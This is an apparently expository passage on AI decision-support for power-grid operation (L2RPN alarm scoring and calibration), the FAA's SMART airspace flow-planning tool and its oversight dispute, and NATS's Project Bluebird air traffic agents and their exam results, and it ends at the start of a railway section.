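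More recent agents have come close to solving the smallest test grid, which has 14 substations. In *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026), an AlphaZero-style agent survived 98.43% of steps on this grid, a figure that is not comparable with the 82% on the grid with 118 substations. A simple reward for survival worked better than elaborate ones, and an agent that received only the line loadings learned faster than one that received all the available data.

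Progress towards use in control rooms is slower. *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of test tasks designed with major TSOs, lists hard physical limits and long-term goals among the unsolved problems. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes real-world deployment as still limited. It also notes that standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward, which does not guarantee that an agent will avoid a catastrophic action in a rare situation.

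### The attention budget

Marot and colleagues chose an active alarm, which the agent should raise when it has low confidence in its own actions. The agent should also name which of three regions of the grid is in trouble. If it showed a confidence level next to every recommendation, the operator would have to keep checking it.

An agent that raised alarms constantly would never miss a failure, but it would be useless. Each alarm therefore uses one unit of a budget that represents the operator's available attention. The budget recovers by 1.5 units per day, up to a maximum of 3. An agent with a full budget can raise three alarms in quick succession, but the budget takes 16 hours to recover from each one.

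If the grid survives the week, the agent gets 100 points for its alarms. If it blacks out, the score depends on the best alarm the agent raised. For an alarm $t$ minutes before the blackout, the score is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \left(\frac{t-35}{25}\right)^2\right)F$$

where $F$ is 1 if the alarm named the right region and about 0.67 if it did not. The ideal warning comes 35 minutes ahead. An alarm 10 minutes ahead or less is too late for the operator to study the problem, and one an hour ahead or more is too vague. Without a usable alarm, the agent gets −200. (The paper prints the formula without the square, but its published scores fit the squared version, which is also the one in Grid2Op's source code.)

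Two of the winning agent's failures show the difference. In a June scenario, the grid blacked out on the fourth day. The agent had raised an alarm 35 minutes earlier and named the right region, so it scored 100. In a December scenario, the blackout came five and a half hours into the week, and the agent raised the alarm only 10 minutes before it. With $t = 10$ the formula gives zero, so the alarm did not count and the agent got −200.

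Alarms make up 30% of the total score and operating performance the other 70%. But an agent that survives the week gets its 100 points however many alarms it raised. A false alarm only uses up budget, so an agent with a full budget has little reason to avoid raising one. In a control room, a false alarm takes up the operator's time and probably makes the next one less convincing. The scores therefore measure missed warnings better than false ones.

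### What the agents achieved

The competition had 100 participants. The winner, xd_silly, and the runner-up, SupremaciaChina, each got through 16 of the 24 test weeks without a blackout. The winner gave a usable warning in five of its eight failures and the runner-up in four of eight. Judging by the scores, only one of those nine alarms earned full marks for the region. The fifth-placed agent's average alarm score was below zero.

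The winner searched for sequences of up to four actions, tested the best ones in simulation, and raised an alarm only if none of them relieved the overload. The runner-up reacted quickly to overloads instead of planning ahead. It used fixed rules and a trained model that estimated whether an alarm was appropriate, and it ran low on budget more often.

In one January scenario, the runner-up raised its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout, which was too early to count. With its alarm budget used up, it made a long series of switching actions that took the grid far from its normal layout, and the grid then blacked out. The winner kept the grid running through that evening and for almost the whole week. When it failed, it still had enough budget for an alarm 20 minutes beforehand.

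Marot and colleagues also tried a simple alarm rule on two other agents. The rule raised an alarm whenever one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave a successful warning in 14 of 24 scenarios with an agent that never acted, but in only 10 with an expert agent that simulated many actions. When they added simulations of possible line failures to the rule, the figures rose to 21 and 13.

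The paper's most useful finding is that improving an agent can make its remaining failures harder to predict, as with Bainbridge's ironies of automation. A passive agent fails in obvious ways that are easy to predict. Once a better agent fixes those problems, the failures that remain are obscure ones.

The 2023 competition scored a different kind of warning, called an alert, for a particular line that the opponent has attacked. If a blackout follows within a set time, Grid2Op checks whether the agent had raised an alert for that line. Raising these alerts is a more precise task than predicting when the whole grid will fail.

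### Whether low confidence predicts failure

An alarm is only useful if the agent is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. A confidence estimate is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The winning agent's alarm depended on whether a short search had found a solution, so it was not a probability.

Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024), in *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, trained a separate model to predict blackouts. They collected nearly 40,000 failures of three agents on the 118-substation grid. Their best model correctly predicted whether the grid was about to fail or would survive in 87% of cases, and did equally well on scenarios RTE had kept separate. Its predictions were much less certain early on, with survival still given an average probability of 38% 25 minutes before a blackout.

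An accuracy of 87% is good for research but not yet good enough for an alarm. Half of the test cases were heading for a blackout, whereas in a real control room almost none would be. If the model wrongly flagged 13% of safe but heavily loaded moments, and the grid was in that state for a tenth of the day (29 five-minute steps), operators would get nearly four false alarms a day, more than twice what the attention budget allows.

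About a tenth of the failures in the dataset left no time for a warning, because the grid collapsed less than 15 minutes after an attack on one line. The attacks are random, so an agent cannot predict one 35 minutes ahead. It could only warn that the grid would collapse if it lost that line, which is a failure of N-1 security that conventional software can already detect.

Newer methods try to separate two reasons for uncertainty. The weather may be unpredictable even though the agent has trained on many similar days, or the situation may be unlike anything in its training. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, trains an agent for local distribution grids to make several estimates of how each action might turn out. If all the estimates show the same wide range of outcomes, the situation is risky but familiar. If they disagree, it is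 probably unfamiliar, and a conventional optimiser takes over from the agent when the disagreement exceeds a set level.

Calibration can still fail when something goes wrong. *GridAnchor* (2026) tests alarms that check claims made by AI agents in an energy system, a different type of AI from the L2RPN agents. It uses past correct claims to set the alarm threshold so that a chosen share of correct claims will trigger false alarms. With a target of 5%, the false alarm rate was 5.07% in normal operation. It rose to 16.74% for correct claims made at the same time as false ones, because these no longer resembled the claims used to set the threshold. An operator would therefore face a higher rate of false alarms during a real incident.

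### Simulated grids and disturbed inputs

The L2RPN agents train and compete in the same simulator, so their scores cannot show how they would do on a real grid. The simulator, Grid2Op, uses proper AC load flows, but it gives each substation only two busbars, while some real substations have more, and its opponent attacks one line at a time. Real transmission networks also have thousands of nodes. Developers of air traffic agents face a similar gap between simulation and reality.

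This gap affects the alarm as well as the action. The 2021 winner raised an alarm when its simulations found no solution. If the simulator wrongly showed that an action would work, the agent would take it and raise no alarm.

Measurements can also be wrong. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, altered the data going to an agent on the 14-substation grid while leaving the grid itself unchanged. With random errors, such as missing or incorrect readings, the agent mostly kept more than 90% of its normal reward and survival time, but needed more actions. They then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to choose which data to alter and when. Against this attacker, reward and survival time both fell below 30%.

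The result suggests that this agent copes fairly well with faulty sensors but is vulnerable to deliberate attacks. Tjhay and colleagues did not test whether a confidence estimate would drop when the agent began to choose badly. Training against attacks may help. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) found that earlier competition winners were vulnerable to a trained attacker, and that training agents against one made them more robust.

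### What an operator can do in 35 minutes

No operators took part in the trust competition; the budget formula represented them. Raising an alarm had no effect on the simulated grid, and the agent carried on until the week ended or the grid blacked out. The competition therefore measured whether a warning came at a suitable time, but not whether an operator could have used it.

The organisers chose the 35 minutes and expected that later competitions might adjust the figure. Thirty-five minutes may be long enough to find and carry out a switching action, but it is far too short if the only solution is a power station that needs hours to start.

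The operator may also have to take over a grid in an unfamiliar configuration. In Lehna and colleagues' data, two agents switched substations, and about 60% of their failures fell into a group where, on average, more than five substations had changed from their starting configuration. The runs in this group also tended to last longest, so the switching did not necessarily cause the failures. But an operator taking over at that point would first have to work out what the agent had done. TenneT's operators wanted to study new plans in advance for much the same reason.

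The formula also assumes that attention recovers at a steady rate, whatever else is happening. During a storm, the agent may need to raise several alarms in an afternoon, just when the operator is busiest. An operator who comes to rely on alarms may take silence to mean that all is well, which can lead to omission errors. Alarm software can also fail silently, as it did before the 2003 North American blackout.

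Researchers could test much of this in Grid2Op by pausing each failed week at the alarm and handing the grid to a trained operator. The number of blackouts the operators prevented would be a better measure of the alarm than how close it came to 35 minutes before the blackout.

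## SMART: planning traffic flows across United States airspace

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both runs air traffic control in the United States and regulates aviation safety, uses SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) to forecast where traffic will exceed capacity and to recommend other routes and departure times. The tool went into use across the country less than five months after its developer won the contract. Controllers still keep the aircraft apart, so a bad recommendation cannot directly put two aircraft on a collision course. But it can make the controllers' job harder, and the FAA has published very little about how likely that is.

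### From competition to nationwide use

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy first mentioned SMART publicly in April 2026. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by Futurism, three companies were competing to build it: Palantir, a data-analysis company; Thales, a French electronics group; and Air Space Intelligence (ASI), a start-up that already supplied airlines. In Flying Magazine's *FAA Developing ATC Tech to Predict the Future* (2026), a Thales director said the FAA aimed to forecast conditions from six months to a few hours ahead.

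The FAA chose ASI on 22 June, and its award announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), covers two products. Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS) will become the main system at the FAA's national Command Center, where flow managers balance traffic against capacity. SMART adds to FMDS by coordinating schedules and routes before aircraft depart. Ryan's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026) puts the contract at $875 million over 12 years. That sum covers more than SMART, although news reports often give it as the price of SMART alone.

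The FAA began using SMART on 21 September for flights at Washington's three main airports: Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. It then added the en-route centres at Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami, according to press reports quoted in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026). Each en-route centre controls aircraft between airports over its own region. On 10 November the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 centres.

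Three months from contract to live use is very quick. According to the FAA's *Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS)*, the agency expected in 2025 to spend five years replacing its existing flow management system with FMDS. ASI presumably adapted software it already had.

The FAA reports that SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights by 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. That is between three and four flights a day over 50 days, with 30 hours of flying saved in total. In the best published example, a flight from Tampa to Dallas arrived 42 minutes sooner.

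These figures cover only the flights that took a new route. They don't include how many recommendations people rejected or whether the reroutes delayed other flights. A sample of 180 reroutes is also too small to reveal rare failures. Even if all 180 had gone perfectly, the true rate of bad reroutes could be as high as 3/180, or about 1.7%, by the usual rule of thumb for 95% confidence.

### What SMART does, and what is not public

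SMART takes in about 200 streams of data, including airline schedules, weather, flight paths, airport capacity and the number of controllers on duty. It uses these to predict traffic flows and find places where demand will exceed capacity. It then recommends routes and times, and updates the forecast and recommendations during the day.

Textbooks write this kind of planning as an optimisation problem. Each flight $f$ has several options, each a combination of route and departure time, and option $o$ has a cost $c_{f,o}$ in delay and fuel. The optimiser picks one option per flight to minimise the total cost, subject to

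$$N_{s,t} \le C_{s,t}$$

for every sector $s$ and period $t$, where $N$ is the number of aircraft in the sector and $C$ is the number its controllers can handle. Both sides of this inequality are forecasts. A late departure changes $N$, while a thunderstorm or a controller calling in sick changes $C$. A grid engineer at least knows the limit of each line fairly well.

It is unclear whether SMART solves a problem of this form. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, refers to "AI" without explaining which parts use machine learning, and the award announcement does not mention AI. Neither document gives the forecasts' error rates or explains how the software weighs delays to one airline against delays to another. The degree of automation is also unclear. The FAA describes SMART as producing recommendations, but according to ABC News' *Questions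 around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026), the launch announcement describes a display of traffic and bottlenecks that specialists use to fix problems, which suggests that people may be doing much of the planning themselves.

When storms form, the FAA blocks off large rectangles of airspace around them. Storms have irregular edges, with gaps that aircraft could safely fly through, and the FAA wants SMART to help planners use those gaps. Flights would take shorter routes but depend more on the forecast, since a gap can close.

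### Who reviews a recommendation

FAA specialists at a SMART centre in Washington look at the data first and send recommendations to the Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. The Command Center passes them to the facilities that control the affected airspace. Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, and Ryan both report that local managers there decide whether to act. According to other accounts, including WFTV's *New AI system launched to assist air traffic controllers with flight routes* (2026), controllers make the final decision. The difference matters because controllers, unlike managers, would have to study a proposal while handling live traffic.

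The three reviews offer less protection if the specialists and the Command Center both rely on SMART's forecast, because they will share its errors, as the plans in GridOptions do. The local manager, who knows which sectors are short of staff or have a faulty radio, probably has the best chance of catching an error. But a local manager sees only part of the route and may hesitate to reject a plan that two offices have already approved.

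Airlines provide another check. At a large American airline, a dispatcher plans each flight and shares responsibility for it with the captain. According to the fact sheet, SMART gives the FAA and airlines a shared view so that they can "identify and agree on" routes and departure times. Chris Sununu, who heads the trade association Airlines for America, welcomed the contract and said airlines were coordinating closely with the FAA. The fact sheet does not explain what happens when a dispatcher disagrees.

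There may also be little time for this, because a reroute around a thunderstorm may have to go through the whole chain before the aircraft reaches the turning point.

### Alaska Airlines and Flyways

The closest thing to a track record is Flyways, ASI's earlier tool for airline dispatchers. Alaska Airlines became its first airline customer in 2021, and Delta and United have since signed up. *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) describes how dispatchers in Seattle use it. Flyways combines traffic, wind and weather data, predicts how conditions will change during the flight, and suggests more efficient routes. The dispatcher can compare options before choosing one.

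Alaska's dispatchers were sceptical at first. Bret Peyton, who manages the airline's network operations control, recalled having to convince them that Flyways was an aid and would not "run rogue". They accepted it fairly quickly once they saw results. ASI's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, has said that changing habits was the hard part, because dispatchers who had spent 10 or 20 years reading static displays now had to base decisions on a prediction.

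Alaska credits Flyways with saving about a million gallons of fuel a year and tens of thousands of hours in the air. But at the rate implied by the FAA's SMART figures, 80 gallons for every 10 minutes, a million gallons is only about 2,100 hours of flying. The hours may be a total over several years, or Alaska may count them differently.

Neither figure measures how often dispatchers accept suggestions or whether they reject the right ones. Five years of use should have produced thousands of accepted and rejected suggestions, and comparing the two groups would be far more informative than the savings.

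Success at an airline may also not carry over to the FAA. When one airline moves a few flights into quiet airspace, that airspace stays fairly quiet. If a national tool sends every airline's flights there, it can fill up, so the planner has to account for the effect of its own advice. The airlines' checks may also not be independent, since dispatchers at three airlines would be checking SMART's proposals with software from the same company. If Flyways and SMART share forecasts, a dispatcher may mistake agreement between them for independent confirmation.

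### Is flow planning safety-critical?

The FAA calls SMART a "planning layer" that works alongside its existing systems, and stresses that controllers remain responsible for separation. This does not necessarily mean that SMART can cause delays but not accidents. That conclusion holds reasonably well for planning on railways, where signalling stops a train however badly the dispatcher has planned.

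It works less well for air traffic, because the main protection against a collision is the controller, whose attention flow planning is supposed to conserve. A controller with too many aircraft has less time to look for conflicts and less room to solve them, whereas a railway signal works just as well when the timetable is too full. Automatic conflict alerts and onboard collision-avoidance equipment are last resorts, and nobody should plan to rely on them.

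A wrong forecast can overload a sector in two ways. SMART can fail to predict a build-up of traffic, so nobody holds flights back. It can also reroute flights from a busy sector into another that turns out to be busier than expected. If it predicts an overload that would not have happened, the result is mostly wasted time and fuel.

Slack is the less obvious part of the problem. As an example with invented numbers, suppose controllers in a sector can handle 18 aircraft and forecast errors follow a bell curve. The table gives the chance that more than 18 arrive, for different plans and typical errors (standard deviations).

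| Aircraft planned | Typical forecast error | Chance of more than 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2 | 2% |
| 14 | 1 | 0.003% |
| 16 | 1 | 2% |
| 16 | 2 | 16% |

A planner using the old forecast schedules 14 aircraft and accepts a 2% risk of overload. A better forecast halves the typical error. If the planner still schedules 14, overloads practically disappear. If the planner schedules 16, the risk goes back to 2% and the airlines get two more flights through. But on an unusual day, when the new forecast is no better than the old one, scheduling 16 carries a 16% risk.

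SMART could therefore make flying safer or less safe, depending on how the FAA uses the improvement. The fact sheet lists more capacity among the benefits, including room for new airlines, cargo operators and "advanced air mobility" aircraft such as air taxis. This suggests the FAA intends to use at least part of the improvement to handle extra traffic, which is a legitimate choice but one about safety margins.

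FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford acknowledged in NPR's *'We can do better,' FAA head says* (2026) that the agency was short of controllers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had noted in January that hiring and certification were not keeping pace with the growth in air travel.

The best argument for the FAA's position is that flow managers already rely on forecasts, and the existing ones are not very good. According to the award announcement, staff often must piece together weather and capacity from many screens and spreadsheets. A planner who sees an overload coming three hours earlier can use milder measures, and the controller may never notice. Even when SMART is wrong, an overload usually builds up over some minutes, so controllers can refuse further aircraft or ask for a ground stop, which keeps flights at their departure airports.

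So SMART needs some safety evidence, but less than software that tells a controller how to resolve a conflict. "Safety-related" is probably a fairer label than the ones the two sides prefer.

### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after the nationwide extension, the FAA stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. More than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the order went out. The timing made people suspicious of SMART, and Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin at first told a reporter "We're looking at that", as Tangermann (2026) reported in *Entire US Airspace Shut Down*. ASI quickly denied any connection.

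Officials soon blamed overloaded switches and routers in the FAA's old telecommunications network, though the investigation was still open. Duffy said SMART is not connected to STARS or ERAM, the systems that show controllers the aircraft near airports and en route. "There's no possible way SMART would have impacted what happened," he said (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*).

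The explanation is convincing for this outage. Keeping SMART separate from the controllers' displays is also good design, because a crash or hack of the planning tool then cannot alter what controllers see. However, the separation does not protect against bad advice, which can still affect the controllers' airspace if people approve it.

### The dispute in Congress

Don Beyer, a Democratic representative from Virginia, was an early sceptic. Graham (2026) reported on 2 October, in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, that a "good conversation" with Bedford had eased some of Beyer's worries. A week later, Beyer and more than two dozen other lawmakers asked the FAA to pause SMART in the Washington area.

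In their letter, published by Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026), they complained that they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports and knew of no effort to train staff. Several sources had told them that frontline workers learned of the launch only days before, or not at all. They also asked why the FAA had chosen Washington for the trial, given that a collision near Reagan National had killed 67 people in January 2025.

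On 13 October, House Democrats separately asked the GAO to audit SMART. They wrote that frontline staff had "little to no input" into its development, and worried that it could interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination usually means a language model making things up. The FAA's descriptions of SMART sound more like conventional forecasting, which makes different errors, such as predicting 14 aircraft when 20 arrive. But the FAA could have resolved this concern by explaining what sort of AI it uses.

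The complaint about training seems stronger, because someone who does not know when a forecast tends to fail can judge a recommendation by little except how plausible it looks. The National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the controllers' union, is well placed to say whether its members received enough training, but neither Ryan's nor Pope's report on the nationwide extension quotes it.

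Bedford says SMART will be "transformational". "We'll make much better decisions if we have better decision-making tools," he told Reuters, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*. The FAA also says that SMART cannot replace controllers or take control of an aircraft. This addresses the fear that AI will run the airspace, but not the lawmakers' questions about testing. Other critics accept the tool but argue that it won't solve the bigger problems of air traffic control, as Rose (2026) reported in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*.

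The lawmakers had also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standard SMART would have to meet before it went national. If the 90 days began at launch, they would end on 20 December. The FAA extended SMART to the whole country on day 50 and did not address the questions about testing and training in its announcement. Ryan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* that by 24 November House Democrats were again asking for details of both, and also for details of oversight.

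### Missing safety evidence

No safety assessment of SMART appears to be public. The FAA normally assesses the risks of changes to the air traffic system internally, so it may well have assessed SMART. Publishing that assessment, if it exists, would answer much of the criticism, though what American rules require the agency to show is a separate question.

Some of the evidence should be easy to collect. Every forecast of how many aircraft will enter a sector can be checked against the actual count a few hours later, so the FAA could publish the errors by sector, weather and how far ahead the forecast was made, alongside the old system's errors. It could also report how often a reroute left another sector over its limit, and how many recommendations each set of reviewers rejected.

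SMART's predictions of overloads are harder to score. If the FAA reroutes flights to prevent a predicted overload and none occurs, nobody can tell whether the prediction was right. The FAA could avoid this problem by recording SMART's predictions in some places without acting on them, which is much easier to do before a nationwide launch than after it.

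## Project Bluebird: examining AI agents on a simulated airspace sector

Project Bluebird concerns the controller's own job of keeping aircraft apart from minute to minute, whereas SMART plans traffic before it reaches the controller. The project is a research partnership between NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. According to sUAS News' *Project Bluebird* (2021), it originally aimed to develop an AI system that would control a section of airspace in live trials, working with human controllers.

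Controllers already have software that predicts flight paths and flags possible conflicts, but it does not suggest what to do about them. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) write in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that ARGOS, a prototype from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, is the closest anyone has come to automating these decisions. ARGOS uses heuristics (practical rules for finding a good enough answer) rather than recent AI methods, and the researchers say it is not yet in operation.

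Bluebird's researchers have built a simulated airspace, several agents that give instructions to the aircraft in it, and an exam based on the one NATS sets its trainee controllers. Both agents with published results failed the exam, although one came close to passing.

### The digital twin

A digital twin is a computer model of a real system that uses data from that system. Bluebird's twin covers the 32 en-route sectors of the London Area Control Centre. It mixes recorded and simulated traffic, as Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*. The user chooses one or more sectors for an agent to control. Aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded paths until they come under the agent's control, when the twin starts simulating them.

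Climbs and descents are hard to predict. The industry's standard model, Eurocontrol's BADA, calculates them from the aircraft's energy. Leaving out a correction for air temperature, the rate of climb is

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{(T-D)\,V}{mg}\,f$$

where $T$ is thrust, $D$ is drag, $V$ is airspeed, $mg$ is weight, and $f$ is the share of the surplus power that goes into gaining height rather than speed. BADA gives one answer for each type of aircraft. In practice, two flights by the same type can differ a lot because of their weight, the airline's procedures and the pilot's choices, most of which the controller does not know.

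The twin keeps BADA's physics but learns some of the inputs from recorded flights. For a descent, it treats drag at height $h$ as

$$D(h) = \mu_D(h) + \sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i(h)$$

Here $\mu_D$ is the average drag curve, each $\phi_i$ is a typical way in which real flights depart from it, and the weight $\alpha_i$ sets how strongly a particular flight departs in that way. Airspeed has a similar formula, and for climbs the twin learns thrust instead of drag. The researchers fit a probability distribution to the weights for each type of aircraft. Each random draw from this distribution produces a different but plausible flight.

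The twin also models uncertainty about wind and pilots. The agent receives a wind forecast, but the simulated aircraft fly through a "true" wind that is hidden from the agent. A simple simulated pilot responds after a delay, and researchers can make it misunderstand an instruction.

Pepper and colleagues compared the twin's predictions with a week of real traffic. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the most common aircraft in this airspace, the twin's average prediction of the descent rate was wrong by 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for BADA. Even the smaller error, if it lasted two minutes, would put the aircraft more than 1,000 feet from its predicted height, and 1,000 feet is the entire vertical separation between aircraft. The test week was in July 2019 and, according to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026), the training data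 came from July to September 2019, so traffic from another year would be a harder test.

The twin must also reproduce the spread of real outcomes. If simulated flights vary less than real ones, an agent will look safer than it is. The researchers checked this on 737-800 flights held out of training by comparing how long real and simulated aircraft took to finish their descent. Matching the two distributions would mean shifting the simulated times by about 32 seconds on average. The share of aircraft that had finished descending by any given time differed by at most about 16 percentage points.

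Keane and colleagues set no pass mark for these figures and do not yet claim that the twin is assured for its intended use. For use in live operations, they would want stricter thresholds, a search for ways the twin can fail, and measures of extreme cases as well as averages. An unusually slow climb or a late pilot response can turn a safe plan into a conflict.

### How the agents choose instructions

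Hawk is a rules-based agent whose developers interviewed controllers and instructors. Its main rules keep aircraft apart, and a second set shortens their routes and reduces the time they spend below cruising height.

Falcon is an optimiser that represents each aircraft's path as a series of waypoints and heights. It generates many variations and shifts the next batch towards those that scored best. It optimises for efficiency, under constraints that include safety and the place and height at which each aircraft must enter the next sector (the exit conditions).

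Like many of the grid agents, other Bluebird agents use reinforcement learning. These agents can produce more small corrections than any controller could read out over the radio, so the researchers developed a method that merges the corrections into single instructions.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, an agent that combines rules with search. Mallard is designed for airspace in which aircraft follow fixed GPS-guided routes, with a parallel lane 3.5 nautical miles to each side.

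As an invented example, two aircraft are flying towards each other along the same route at 34,000 feet. They are 120 nautical miles apart and each covers 8 miles a minute, so the gap closes by 16 miles a minute. It will fall below the five-mile minimum in (120 − 5)/16, or about 7.2 minutes. Mallard would handle this as follows:

1. It simulates the next hour and finds the conflict. It also simulates different winds, slow pilots and 15 minutes without radio contact.
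2. It classifies the conflict as head-on, level and at similar speeds, and looks up a ranked list of strategies. Moving both aircraft sideways comes first, followed by sending one of them lower.
3. It edits both flight plans so that each aircraft moves into the lane on its own left. Because they are flying in opposite directions, this puts them on opposite sides of the route, 7 miles apart.
4. It simulates the whole sector again. If one of the aircraft now conflicts with a third, Mallard tries to solve that conflict too, making up to three changes in a row. If this fails, it undoes the sideways move and tries sending one aircraft down to 33,000 feet.
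5. It accepts the first plan that keeps every aircraft safe. It tells both aircraft to take their left lanes, and to return to the route once they have passed each other.

The return depends on where the aircraft are, not on the time, so the plan still works if a headwind slows one of them. If the radio fails, both aircraft stay in their lanes.

The margin is small, however. Kent and colleagues assume that each aircraft stays within a mile of the centre of its lane, so two aircraft that each drifted a full mile towards the other would be exactly five miles apart. This assumption relies on the navigation standard RNAV 1, which requires such accuracy for only 95% of flying time.

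If Mallard finds no safe plan, it sends both aircraft to unoccupied heights and alerts the controller. For everyday use, Kent and colleagues propose showing the controller a simple display of planned paths and instructions to review, with the reasoning available on request. So far they have tested Mallard only on a few simplified scenarios and discussed its logic with controllers.

### The exam

Hawk and Falcon have taken an exam based on NATS's Basic course, the five-month first stage of controller training. Trainees practise about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway and then take a test on exercises they have not seen. Carvell and colleagues recreated the sector, the exercises and the test in the twin. When they replayed trainees' instructions from the three test exercises, the twin's aircraft were on average within about a quarter of a mile horizontally and 40 feet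 vertically of their positions in the college simulator.

An agent controls traffic in three 30-minute exercises. An instructor watches and grades four competencies: safety, controlling (giving effective instructions), planning, and coordination (handing over each aircraft as agreed with the next sector). A certified assessor reads the instructors' reports and decides whether each competency is satisfactory. The assessor can overlook a small isolated error but not a pattern of errors. An agent must be satisfactory in all four competencies to pass. The table shows which competencies the assessor found satisfactory.

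| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In January, three of Hawk's aircraft missed their agreed exit heights, one by enough to affect two other sectors. Hawk's plans were also short-term. The developers changed Hawk to spot conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position sooner, and in August every aircraft left the sector at its agreed height. Falcon met its exit conditions from the start because they were built in as constraints, but its highly optimised paths were less orderly than the techniques trainees learn.

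Safety was the hardest competency for both agents, although the assessors' published comments record no loss of separation by either. The assessor gave one example of Hawk issuing an unsafe instruction and six of it failing to "ensure" separation. To ensure separation, controllers learn to give instructions that stay safe even if no further instruction follows.

Suppose one aircraft is level at 32,000 feet, and another at 30,000 feet needs to climb to 34,000 across its path. The software predicts that they will pass eight miles apart. An agent that relies on the prediction clears the second aircraft straight to 34,000 feet, and the two usually pass safely. A trained controller clears it to 31,000 feet first, and higher once the two have passed. The aircraft then stay separated even if the second one climbs slowly or its radio fails.

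In its own account, published by the industry body CANSO, the team attributes one agent's failure to a lack of processing power rather than to its method or logic. The team planned to test that agent again later in 2025, but Carvell and colleagues report a second round only for Hawk.

The marking seems reasonably consistent. At least seven instructors independently marked each of 19 runs, some controlled by trainees and some by agents. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.64, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement. They agreed as closely about agents as about trainees. This is enough to show that the marks reflect real differences between the runs, though a single instructor's grade is still only a rough measure.

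### What a pass would prove

The exam's main advantage is that it reveals faults that counting losses of separation would miss. Both agents would have looked safe on that count alone. The developers also learned from the written reports what to fix, and Hawk went from no satisfactory grades to three in seven months.

A pass would be harder to interpret. Even for people, the Basic exam leads to more training, not directly to a job controlling live traffic. The exam can also leave out some abilities because nearly every human candidate has them. A person who can plan a safe climb will probably also notice when a pilot sounds confused, suspect a faulty display and ask for help when something makes no sense. An agent may do well on the exercises without any of these abilities.

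Carvell and colleagues deliberately left out communication and human factors. An agent sends text commands from a fixed list and can instruct several aircraft at once. It does not have to check that a pilot has repeated an instruction correctly, confirm the identity of an arriving aircraft, or agree a solution with the controller of a neighbouring sector. In a control room, these steps are some of the ways people catch each other's mistakes. However, the exam still includes "maintains focus despite varying traffic levels", which is a challenge for a trainee but hardly for a program.

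The exam is also short. Ninety minutes without a loss of separation is compatible with a true rate of up to two losses an hour, by the usual rule of thumb for 95% confidence. Instructors have watched a human trainee for months before the exam and know from long experience how people fail, but they know much less about how an agent will behave when the traffic changes slightly.

The twin can run one sector at about 50 times real speed, so much longer tests are possible. An agent that kept up could control traffic for more than 1,000 simulated hours in a day. The twin already measures safety automatically, including whether aircraft would stay separated without further instructions. Researchers could use these measures to find the worst moments in a long test and ask instructors to judge them. This would provide far better evidence than three exercises.

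For now, the exam is more useful for ruling agents out than for approving them. An agent that cannot ensure separation in exercises written for beginners is not ready for live traffic. The published grades cover only a rules-based agent and an optimiser, so they cannot be used to predict how well a machine-learning agent would do. The exam also tests the agent without a human controller. If NATS used Hawk as a decision-support tool, safety would also depend on whether controllers rejected its bad instructions, which would need to be tested in experiments with controllers.

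### Progress towards live traffic

Bluebird's next goal is a shadow trial, in which an agent receives live data and decides what it would do while human controllers handle the real aircraft. Richard Cannon, who leads the research at NATS, told IBTimes UK that the team aimed to do this by the end of the project in 2026. Several years of operational trials would probably follow before NATS considered a computer-controlled system.

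In January 2026, Keane and colleagues wrote that the project had recently gained access to live data but that the shadow trial was still an aim. As of early December, the partners do not appear to have published any results from such a trial. The twin already has a less risky use. NATS (2026) reports using a platform based on the technology to assess applicants for controller training in autumn 2025.

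A shadow trial would show whether an agent can cope with real traffic and with data that arrives late or incomplete. It could not fully show whether the agent's instructions were safe, because the real aircraft would be following the human controller's instructions. If the agent turned an aircraft that the controller left alone, the twin would have to simulate what happened next, so the evidence would still depend on the twin's accuracy. Aircraft in neighbouring sectors would also stay on their real paths, even where their controllers would have reacted to the agent's decision.

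## Railway timetables and rescheduling after disruption

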